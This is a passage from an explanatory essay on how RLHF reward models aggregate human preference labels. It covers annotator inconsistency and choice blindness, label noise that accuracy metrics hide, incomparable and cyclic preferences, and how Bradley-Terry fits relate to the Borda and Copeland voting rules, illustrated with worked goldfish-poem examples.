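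Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it can't be ordinary noise. A less worrying explanation is that their measure of inconsistency creates this pattern. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in harmfulness, so an annotator who rates one 10 and the other 90 may be reading carefully but will look inconsistent. An annotator who rates every privacy prompt 95 will look consistent and have a high average. Guessing could also produce part of the pattern, because someone who guesses evenly across a 100-point scale averages about 50, which is lenient if most of the prompts are seriously harmful.

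In a simulation in the paper's appendix, the researchers drew five annotators at a time and took a majority vote. The verdict differed from the full pool's on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half. Verdicts on borderline prompts depend on who answers, which is a problem for a developer who relies on five people per prompt, whether or not the people who gave the lenient answers had real opinions.

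### Choices that people don't recognise

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the face they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tried the same trick on annotation. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, a new page showed the selected response on its own and asked them to justify choosing it. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the rejected response, labeled as their choice. Participants reported 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four.

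Some participants defended at length the response they had not chosen. One had chosen an answer explaining that people came to associate the planet Venus, the "morning star", with the Devil. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, but the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

Several of the results suggest that these people did have a preference to begin with. Wu used language models, with manual checks, to trace the content of each justification. In 69 of the 200 swaps, the justification fitted the response that the participant had originally chosen, although the page showed the other one. Only 42 justifications clearly drew on the swapped text. Another 71 were too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it". Some people may also have noticed the swaps and not said so. Nine participants who reported no swaps during the task described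 the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

The swap came after the click, when the participant could no longer see the two responses side by side. Missing it shows poor memory for an unfamiliar text, or trust in what the page displayed. Someone can have a good reason to prefer one of two paragraphs and still fail to recognise it a minute later. In real annotation nobody swaps the responses and the label records the original click, so the 91% figure is not an error rate for labels.

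There is some evidence on the other side. In earlier experiments that Wu reviews, when people's choices of faces were swapped, the swaps carried over into their later choices, and secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted their voting intentions. Preferences that a false report can change were probably not held very firmly. A more direct test would be to show people the same pair of responses on another day and see whether they choose the same one. Wu lists this as future work.

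Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had picked a response they had rejected. Nine of them almost always objected, but they could reread their earlier reasoning in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false claims, up from 1.5%.

### Why accuracy hides bad labels

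Wu tested how much unreliable labels matter by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a random share of the roughly 160,000 training pairs in the same Anthropic dataset, then training reward models on the altered data. The two models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, the share of test pairs where it scores the chosen response higher. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5. The average margin between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

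The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this. Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer goldfish poem A to poem B, and that a share $q$ of the labels then flips at random. The share of labels for A becomes

$$0.75(1-q) + 0.25q = 0.75 - 0.5q.$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, 70% of them favor A, and the fitted gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. With 30% flipped, 60% favor A and the gap is 0.41. Accuracy depends only on which poem scores higher, and A scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. But the tilt formula uses the size of the gap, so at β = 5, flipping 30% of the labels cuts A's advantage from the earlier factor of 243 to about 8.

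If every gap shrank in the same proportion, a developer could make up for it by raising β. The experiment suggests that the damage is less even. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on clean labels. Its accuracy hardly moved because some pairs went from right to wrong while others went from wrong to right. (Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs.)

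Wu also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, with up to 64 candidate responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the selected responses with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit of selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared when half the labels were swapped, as we should expect, since the labels are then pure noise. More usefully, Wu found that even the reward model trained on half-swapped labels gave its selected responses higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would think selection was working.

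Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, but swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. If annotators are least reliable on close calls, as seems likely, random swapping understates the harm. However, Wu's direct evidence that close calls are more vulnerable comes from the language-model judges, and the human study doesn't give a realistic figure for the share of labels that are wrong.

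### When inconsistency averages out

One can accept most of these findings and still trust the pooled result. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model was built for choices that vary in this way. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right reading of a constructed preference, but they object that the model also treats guesses, and answers that follow irrelevant features, as preferences.

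Guesses are fairly harmless if they are independent of one another and favour neither response. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators have a view, and 48 of them prefer A. The other 40 guess, and split evenly. A then wins by 68 to 32, and the fitted gap is ln(68/32) ≈ 0.75. Without the guessers it would have been ln(48/12) ≈ 1.39. The guesses shrink the gap but don't change the order. However, a developer needs more labels to see the order reliably. A majority of five randomly drawn annotators would favour B about 19% of the time, compared with about 6% if everyone had a view.

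Now suppose the 40 people without a view all choose B because it sounds more official or more familiar. B wins by 52 to 48, although people with a view prefer A by four to one. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

Errors that follow the order of presentation are easier to correct. Wu describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. If an annotation form always showed the same model's responses on the right, that model would gain an advantage that adding annotators could not remove. If the developer randomises the sides, the bias favours each model about equally often and cancels out. Wording is harder to randomise, because it is part of the response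 that people are judging.

Both patterns appear in the PluriHarms ratings. Two of the equivalent prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app, one on behalf of "a security researcher" and the other from someone studying penetration testing. More than a fifth of annotators scored them over 30 points apart, but the differences went in both directions, and the two averages were 48.2 and 49.3. About as many annotators gave the two reactor prompts very different scores, but those differences mostly went in one direction, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two requests are equivalent, wording alone moved the average by 15 points, and a larger sample would have measured that error more precisely without making it smaller.

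## Incomparable and context-dependent preferences: when one score cannot represent them

Better annotators would remove many of these errors, but even someone who reads carefully, has a settled view and reports it accurately may have preferences that no single score can represent. The same is true of a group of people who all think alike.

### What a single score requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can score options so that a higher score always means preferred and an equal score always means indifferent only if the person's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C.

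The Bradley-Terry model needs a third property, because its scores must also produce the right percentages. In that model the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$. Multiplying odds adds the score gaps, so

$$\text{odds}(A:C) = \text{odds}(A:B)\times\text{odds}(B:C).$$

This product rule is why two 75% majorities led to a prediction of 90% for the goldfish poems. It is much stricter than transitivity, which only requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C.

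### Neither better nor equally good

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either. If they were, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that seems wrong. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, versions of it that concern preferences go back to the 1950s.

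It works for poems as well. Let X be a joking poem about a goldfish, Y a poem in neat couplets with a clumsy last line, and Y+ the same couplets with that line repaired. Suppose that:

1. Y is neither better nor worse than X.
2. Y+ is better than Y.
3. Y+ is not better than X.

If X and Y were equally good, the second premise would make Y+ better than X, which contradicts the third. So X and Y are not equally good either.

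Critics of this argument can reply that one poem might be better, or the two exactly equal, without anyone being able to tell. They can also reply that "better" might be vague, like "bald", with borderline cases where it is neither true nor false that one poem is better. Chang accepts the argument but thinks the items can still be compared. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par".

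More careful annotators might eventually produce a ranking if the problem is ignorance, but not if it is vagueness or parity. A narrower question can help in every case because things are comparable or incomparable only in some respect, as Chang (2013) stresses in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*. For example, annotators could easily say which poem rhymes more regularly. But a general assistant needs a score for the whole poem, and one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. Chang (2005) points out in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that this rules out a fourth relation such as parity.

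### What happens when developers fit a score anyway

Suppose annotators must pick one option from each pair. They split evenly between X and Y and between X and Y+, but 95% choose Y+ over Y. The odds of Y+ over Y are then 19 to 1, and the odds of Y over X are 1 to 1. Under the product rule, Y+ should beat X by 19 to 1, or 95% of the time, but annotators choose it only 50% of the time.

The fitted scores have to compromise. Set X's score to 0. Because X does equally well against both versions of the couplets, their scores lie at equal distances on either side of it, $-d$ for Y and $d$ for Y+. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when each response's predicted wins match its actual wins. For Y+ this means

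$$\sigma(d) + \sigma(2d) = 0.50 + 0.95 = 1.45,$$

which gives $d \approx 0.66$.

| Comparison | Annotators' choices | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Y+ over Y | 95% | 79% |
| Y+ over X | 50% | 66% |
| X over Y | 50% | 66% |

The fit understates how serious annotators thought the clumsy line was, and creates two preferences they don't have. Strong training magnifies these false preferences. If the base policy writes the three poems equally often, at β = 5 the trained policy writes Y+ about 96% of the time and X less than 4%.

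Collecting more labels on the pair with the clear winner only moves the error to the other pairs. If almost all the comparisons were between Y and Y+, the model would get close to 95% there, but its prediction for Y+ over X would rise to about 81%. If annotators never compared Y with Y+, all three scores would be equal and the clumsy line would not lower the score. Replacing the logistic curve with another increasing function of the score gap doesn't help either, because an even split still means equal scores. X would have to score the same as both Y and Y+, so Y and Y+ would have to score the same as each other.

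People's choices here depend on how similar the options are as well as how good they are. Y and Y+ differ in only one line, so nearly everyone chooses between them based on that line. When people compare either one with X, that line is one of many considerations.

The economist Gérard Debreu described a related problem in 1960, using recordings of music. Suppose a customer is equally likely to choose a Debussy quartet or a Beethoven symphony, and the shop then adds a second recording of the same symphony. The customer will probably still choose Debussy about half the time and split the rest between the two Beethoven recordings, a pattern called the similarity effect. But if each pair is an even match, all three scores are equal, and the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to larger sets, which makes choice probabilities proportional to $e^r$, gives Debussy only a third. The tilt formula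 has the same form, so near-copies of one answer can take probability from a different answer that people like just as much.

### What a tie option recovers

If annotators have to choose between two poems, X and Y, and think neither is better, their choices may split evenly, but equal quality, guessing or firm disagreement would produce the same split. A tie option at least records that an annotator declined to rank the poems. To find out whether she thinks they are equal, the developer can show her X again beside Y+, a slightly improved version of Y. If she thought X and Y were exactly equal, she should now choose Y+.

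Information about ties is preserved only if the model can represent it. Counting a tie as half a win for each side produces the same 50% figures and the same faulty fit as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative in which a person prefers A to B only when A's score exceeds B's by more than a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1, scores of −0.6 for Y, 0 for X and 0.6 for Y+ fit the preferences, because Y+ beats Y by 1.2 and X ties with both. But a second improvement of the same size would raise the couplets to 1.8, and the model would then predict that people prefer them to X, even if people still thought neither was better.

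Intervals are more flexible. Each response gets a range of values, and A beats B only if A's whole range lies above B's. X can then have a wide range that overlaps with several improved versions of Y. This fails once X can be improved too. Suppose X+ beats X and Y+ beats Y, but X+ ties with Y, and Y+ ties with X. Then

$$\max X < \min X^+ \le \max Y < \min Y^+ \le \max X,$$

which is impossible, since it makes the top of X's range lower than itself. Chang also doubts that any reasonable interval model can represent parity.

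### Preferences that go in a circle

Some violations of transitivity hardly matter for a reward model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but someone who dislikes sugar clearly prefers the first cup to the last, so indifference is not transitive. The Bradley-Terry model can closely approximate this pattern. If the drinker chose the less sweet of two neighbouring cups 50.07% of the time, the product rule would give a 95% chance of choosing the first cup over the last, and no realistic experiment could distinguish 50.07% from an even split.

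Cycles of strict preference are a bigger problem. Consider three bets:

- A: a 30% chance of $5.00
- B: a 35% chance of $4.50
- C: a 40% chance of $4.00

Someone who ignores differences of five percentage points and picks the larger prize will choose A over B and B over C. But the difference in probability between A and C is too large to ignore, so they choose C over A. Tversky studied choices between gambles of this kind in 1969. To allow for people who waver, he used a condition called weak stochastic transitivity, under which someone who chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time should also choose A over C at least half the time. He argued that wavering alone can't explain violations of this condition.

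Researchers still disagree about what such violations show. Ranyard and Taylor, in *intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably violated the condition. *Transitivity of preferences* argues that a person can violate it without ever having a cyclic preference. For example, someone might rank three options ABC, BCA or CAB with equal probability, depending on their mood. Each ranking is transitive, but they would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Pooling the choices of three people, one with each ranking, gives the same figures. The paper found that data from many of the studies designed to produce intransitive choices fit a mixture of transitive rankings.

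Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries that might produce cyclic preferences. They report that cycles could be the most common pattern, even after they considered whether noisy transitive preferences could explain the results. People probably do have some cyclic preferences, but experiments with options chosen to produce cycles can't show how common they are when people compare ordinary chatbot responses.

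*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference learning, explains preference cycles as the result of different attributes dominating different comparisons. An annotator might go by tone when two answers are about equally accurate, and by accuracy when one is much more accurate. If annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A 75% of the time each, every response wins equally often, so the best-fitting scores are equal. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if annotators had no preference.

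A single score per option cannot represent cyclic preferences, but losing the cycle might be an improvement. In the standard argument against such preferences, a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps she has her original stamp and 30 cents less. The argument assumes that she will pay for every such swap, whatever she has already spent. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that her preferences need correcting, and giving the stamps equal scores doesn't show which preference to correct.

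### Evidence from annotation

Two common annotation formats, rankings and ratings, can't reveal cyclic preferences. The pairs that developers extract from a ranking are always transitive, and so are comparisons between numerical ratings. The contradictory ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found are therefore evidence of inconsistency, not of intransitivity. To detect a cycle among three responses, a developer would have to show the same person all three pairs separately, ideally more than once.

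*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how its developers prepared preference data for a family of reward models, reports that cycles are more common for subjective and controversial prompts. When labels form a cycle that conflicts with a trusted reward model, the developers correct those labels or give them less weight. This may remove mistakes, but a reward model that gives each response a single score conflicts with every cycle, so the procedure would also remove cycles that reflect real preferences.

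The evidence is better for language models, which now supply many labels. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open-weight models choose between pairs of jokes, people in moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes, varying the prompts and the order of presentation. In nearly all cases, the choices were more intransitive than any single ranking with independent noise could explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better, although one ranking was enough for some models and tasks.

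### Scoring pairs instead of responses

A general preference model takes two responses together and returns a score $s(A,B)$ for the pair, with

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s(A,B)\big), \qquad s(A,B) = -s(B,A).$$

The second condition makes the two probabilities add up to one. For the poems, the model can reproduce all three percentages by storing 0 for X against Y, 0 for X against Y+, and ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for Y+ against Y. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that models of this type can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles. But these models don't solve the problem of completeness, because a pair score of 0 doesn't show whether two poems are equal or on a par.

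Comparing 64 candidates pair by pair takes 2,016 evaluations, against 64 with a reward model. The General Preference Model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives each response a list of numbers and computes pair scores from those lists. In the simplest version, each response has two numbers and

$$s(A,B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, as required. If the three responses are arrows of equal length pointing 120 degrees apart, each beats the next and the last beats the first.

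Training also has to change, since there is no longer a score to maximise. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a two-stage method that first fits the preference model and then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy can beat more than half the time. In the poem case, any mixture of X and Y+ qualifies, including either poem alone. A policy that sometimes writes Y doesn't qualify, because Y+ would beat it more than half the time. The method therefore rules out Y, the flawed poem, but leaves open the balance between X and Y+, which a penalty for moving away from the base policy could settle. This result is much closer to what annotators reported than a policy that writes Y+ 96% of the time.

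### Whether an approximation is good enough

Developers can reply that all models simplify, and that a single score makes better use of limited data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) supports the second point with an example in which true preferences fit a single score. With K responses, a reward model learns about each one from all K−1 comparisons involving it, whereas an unrestricted pairwise model learns each pair separately. The upper bound on the pairwise model's error is larger by a factor of order √K, or roughly 8 for 64 responses, and larger errors give training more to exploit. The result compares upper bounds in a case that suits the reward model, so it can't show which method works better when preferences break the product rule.

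The fitted scores for the three poems also do better than the table suggests. Two of the pairs are even splits, so no model could predict more than 65% of these choices, and a single score per poem reaches that maximum. If X and Y+ are on a par, a user who always receives Y+ gets a poem no worse than X, though users as a whole get less variety.

The size of the gaps is harder to defend. Annotators' choices between Y and Y+ imply a gap of 2.94, but the fitted gap is 1.33. Suppose the developer adds a 2-point bonus for short poems, which Y receives but Y+ misses by one word. The total reward now favours Y, the version with the clumsy line, even though 95% of annotators rejected it. With a gap of 2.94, Y+ would still have won. Checking the reward model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the model ranks all three poems as well as any model could.

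A compromise is to keep single scores and add a correction for each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) develops a model that separates these two parts. In the poem case, the scores are −0.98 for Y, 0 for X and 0.98 for Y+, and a circular correction adds 0.98 in favour of Y+ over Y, Y over X, and X over Y+. Adding the correction to the score differences gives exactly 2.94 for Y+ over Y and 0 for the other two pairs. A developer could estimate the scores from all the data and fit the circular correction only where there are enough comparisons to support it.

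## Majority, average or compromise: which preference a single reward favours

Even if every annotator has a complete, consistent ranking and reports it accurately, the developer has to combine the rankings of people who disagree. The combined score could follow the majority's preference, the average benefit to everyone, or a compromise that few people rank last.

In a hypothetical example, ten annotators rank three poems about goldfish. Poem A is in neat couplets, B has a joke about memory, and C is a copy of B with a weaker last line. Six annotators rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and four rank them B, C, A. A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other poems head to head. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairwise comparisons gives B the highest score.

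| Poem | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The fitted model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, although only 40% did. Training then widens the gap. If the base policy writes the three poems equally often, the trained policy writes B about 82% of the time at β = 5.

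### Why the fit follows the Borda score

The Borda score is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule behind it in the 18th century. Halpern and colleagues trace its link to the Bradley-Terry model back to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments, and note that several people have rediscovered it since. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved the link for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

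The proof assumes unlimited data, the same number of comparisons for every pair, and a model that can give each response any score. Let $P(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who choose $a$ over $b$.

1. For one pair, the average loss is $P(a,b)\log(1+e^{-d}) + (1-P(a,b))\log(1+e^{d})$, where $d = r_a - r_b$. If we raise $r_a$ slightly, this loss changes at the rate $\sigma(d) - P(a,b)$, which is the predicted share minus the actual share.
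2. At the minimum, a small change in $r_a$ makes no difference to the total loss. The rates for all of $a$'s opponents therefore add up to zero, which means
$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \ne a} P(a,b).$$
3. Add ½ to both sides, as if $a$ had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r_a)$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r_z)$ and $z$ runs over all the responses. This function is the same whichever response we started from, and it always rises with $t$.
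4. The right side rises with $a$'s Borda score. So if one response has a higher Borda score than another, it also has a higher reward, and vice versa.

For poem A, the second step gives σ(−0.31) + σ(1.24) ≈ 0.42 + 0.78 = 1.20, which matches its actual wins, 0.6 + 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores. This keeps the solution finite even when a response wins every comparison, and it preserves the ranking by Borda score.

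Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broadly acceptable responses and penalising divisive ones. That fits the example, because nobody ranks B last and four people rank A last. Critics complain that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

### How a worse copy changes the winner

Calling B a compromise makes the result sound more principled than it is. Without C, A leads B by ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. All ten annotators prefer B to C, which gives B ten wins but no evidence about whether B is better than A. Anyone who wanted A to lead again could add a worse copy of A that all ten annotators rank just below A. This would raise A's Borda score to 0.73 and lower B's to 0.60.

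The result therefore depends on which responses the developer happens to compare. Suppose the developer draws both members of each pair at random from a large pool, and C makes up a share $c$ of it. If we count a response's comparisons with itself as ties, B's Borda score minus A's is

$$0.4c - 0.1(1-c) = 0.5c - 0.1.$$

B leads when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and otherwise A leads, although no annotator has changed their mind.

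Near-copies are common in real data because language models write most of the candidates and often phrase the same answer in several ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding a near-copy can substantially change the rewards that a standard fit gives to other responses. In their experiment on answers to a single prompt, with language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard reward model much more than a version that gives less weight to responses similar to others. One prompt is a small test, and the weighted version needs a measure of which responses count as similar.

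Annotators can exploit the same weakness by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, if three of A's six supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's Borda score would drop from 0.7 to 0.55, and A would win with 0.6. Paid crowd workers may have little reason to do this, but users with a political or commercial interest might have one.

### When developers take a majority vote first

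Many developers record only the majority's choice on each pair, which produces a different ranking. In the example, the majority prefers A to both B and C, and B to C. The reward model is trained only on these three results, so it ranks the poems A, B, C. Taking the majority first produces Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none.

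Two developers could therefore show the same poems to the same ten people and train their models to favour different poems. Training on all the labels favours B, while training on only the majority labels favours A, so the claim that RLHF learns the majority view is true only of the second procedure.

The number of labels per pair also matters. Suppose the public splits 60–40 in the same way, and the developer asks a few randomly chosen people about each pair. With three people per pair, the majority picks A over B 65% of the time, and A over C equally often. The Borda scores of the majority labels are then 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B, so B still leads. With five people per pair, the scores are 0.68 for A and 0.66 for B. Paying for two more labels per pair therefore reverses the ranking, and the developer probably wouldn't know it.

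### How much people care

Both procedures count choices without measuring how much is at stake for each person. Suppose the six annotators who choose A over B would each gain 1 unit of benefit from it, and the other four would each lose 3. Choosing A changes the total benefit by 6 − 12 = −6, so B is better overall, although 60% choose A. If the four each lost only 1 unit, A would be better by 2 units, but the labels would be the same.

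The labels carry a little more information if people sometimes choose the option they like less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who gains 1 from A chooses it 73% of the time, and someone who loses 3 chooses it 5% of the time. A then gets 46% of the labels, so B wins, which agrees with the total. But the logistic curve flattens for large differences, so if the four lost 30 each, A's share would fall only to 44%. And if the six gained 2 and the four lost 4, A would win with 54% of the labels, though the total would still favour B.

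Procaccia and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the average reward from comparisons, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited labels. A developer who wants the average can ask for ratings instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that fitting a model to people's utilities by least squares gives the average utility, but this works with ratings only if they measure utility on the same scale for everyone. An annotator who uses only 1s and 5s will have more influence than one who stays between 3 and 4, whether or not the first has stronger preferences.

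The average isn't the only reasonable target either. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first.

### How much benefit a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average benefit can be lost when a developer sees only comparisons. They gave each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assumed that user $i$ chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta[u_i(a) - u_i(b)])$. Here η measures how consistently people choose what is better for them. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with tilt strength.) A method's distortion is

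$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility under the method}}.$$

A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy. A distortion of 3 means that, for some population, it achieves only a third of what the best policy would.

Suppose η = 5, so that someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time. Let 2.5% of users value response $a$ at 1 and everything else at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value $a$ at 0 and every other response at 0.01. The first group almost always chooses $a$, which cancels the slight preference against it in the much larger second group, whose choices are nearly random. Every pair of responses therefore splits 50–50, and the labels don't distinguish $a$ from the other responses, even though its average utility is about 0.025 and theirs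 is about 0.010.

The ratio of about 2.5 is the worst that can happen in this construction, and it comes from the shape of the logistic curve. In general it equals

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to η/2 once η is large. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each user supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below $D(\eta)$. Maximal lotteries, a voting rule that may answer with a mixture of responses, reaches that limit exactly.

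Standard RLHF does worse. If there is no limit on how far training can move the model from the base policy, the model ends up producing the response with the highest Borda score. Its distortion is then at most $D(\eta)^2$, which is about 6.4 at η = 5, and for large η it is at least roughly η, twice the unavoidable amount.

A penalty for moving away from the base policy can make matters much worse. With η still at 5, suppose 97% of users value response $a$ at 0.2, $b$ at 0 and $c$ at 1, while the other 3% value $b$ at 1 and both $a$ and $c$ at 0. In a direct comparison, users would choose $a$ over $b$ 71% of the time. But suppose 99% of the responses that the developer draws for comparison are $c$. Against $c$, $b$ wins 3.6% of the time because the 3% strongly prefer it, while $a$ wins 3.2% of the time, so the fit ranks $b$ above $a$.

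This mistake is harmless if the trained policy can write $c$, which has the highest score. If the base policy almost never writes $c$, the penalty effectively limits training to $a$ and $b$, and training favours $b$. The average utility is then 0.03, whereas $a$ would have given 0.19. Gölz and colleagues proved that in cases like this RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. If the developer selects the responses in each pair less independently, the distortion has no upper limit.

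These are worst cases, and a ratio can be large even when the absolute loss is small. In the first example, even the best response was worth only 0.025 on average. The exponential result also applies only when the compared responses differ greatly from what the base policy writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. That case is more reassuring for a developer who collects labels on the model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues are more worried about Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard now called LMArena, which ranks language models with the same kind of fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

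### Majorities that go in a circle

In the example of the three poems, a majority preferred A to the others, so the majority view was well defined. It is not well defined if four annotators rank the poems A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B. Seven of the ten then prefer A to B, seven prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. These pooled choices form a Condorcet cycle even though each annotator's ranking is consistent, as with the mixture of three rankings in the previous section.

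The reward model still produces a ranking. The Borda scores are 0.55 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.45 for C, so A comes first and C last, although 60% prefer C to A. Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. No ranking can agree with the majority on every pair, so a developer who wants to follow the majority has to choose at least one pair on which to go against it.

Liu and colleagues proved that some reward function agrees with the majority on every pair of responses unless the majority's preferences contain a cycle. They also showed that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses $n$ grows, if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions, including one in which every ranking is equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle then approaches 1 exponentially fast. A Condorcet winner also becomes rare, and with three annotators the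 probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

Random rankings probably exaggerate how common cycles are, because real annotators share many judgements. Nearly everyone, for example, prefers a correct answer to gibberish. A cycle among bad responses also does little harm, because the trained policy will rarely write any of them. The missing Condorcet winner matters more, because it concerns the response that a strongly trained policy would converge on.

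### How a reward can reverse a unanimous preference

Under the assumptions of the Borda proof, a reward model always scores B above C if everyone prefers B to C. B does at least as well as C against every third response and beats C directly, so its Borda score is higher. But real reward models can't set each response's score independently. They compute scores from features that responses share, which lets them score responses that nobody has compared. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this restriction can make a reward model score one response above another even when every annotator prefers the other.

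They studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of fixed features. A version of their construction uses two features, humour and clarity, and six responses:

| Response | Humour | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| a′ | 1.9 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| b′ | 0.9 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | −0.1 | 0.05 |

Sixty per cent of annotators judge a response by its humour plus four times its clarity. The other 40% dislike humour and don't care about clarity. Both groups prefer c′, which is clearer but less funny than c. The first group values the added clarity more than the lost humour, and the second group prefers less humour.

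The Bradley-Terry fit uses one weight for humour and one for clarity. When all annotators compare all pairs, the weights are about 0.22 and 0.09. Response c then scores 0 and c′ scores −0.018, so the reward model wrongly ranks c higher. Ranking this pair correctly would require weighting clarity more than twice as heavily as humour. But the loss depends mostly on the 12 pairs whose responses have different letters, where the differences are large, and more weight on humour fits those pairs better.

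Ge and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur with a wide range of loss functions. Taking a majority vote first doesn't solve it, since every linear method that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can also violate unanimity. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a small, easily corrected error in the original proof that doesn't affect the result. They also describe later work by Hollender and Kraiczy, who found that more flexible rewards, built from polynomials of limited degree, can fail in the same way. Unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, but the reward can still contradict a majority.

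It is harder to say how often this happens. Developers usually train a reward model's features together with its final score, which gives the model much more freedom than two fixed features allow. On a real dataset with labels from individual annotators, Nasipuri and colleagues found that their linear method produced about 16% fewer violations of majority and unanimous preferences combined than a linear Bradley-Terry fit. So the standard linear fit makes avoidable errors of this kind on real data, but this result doesn't show how many a large neural network would make.

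### How reward models score divided opinions

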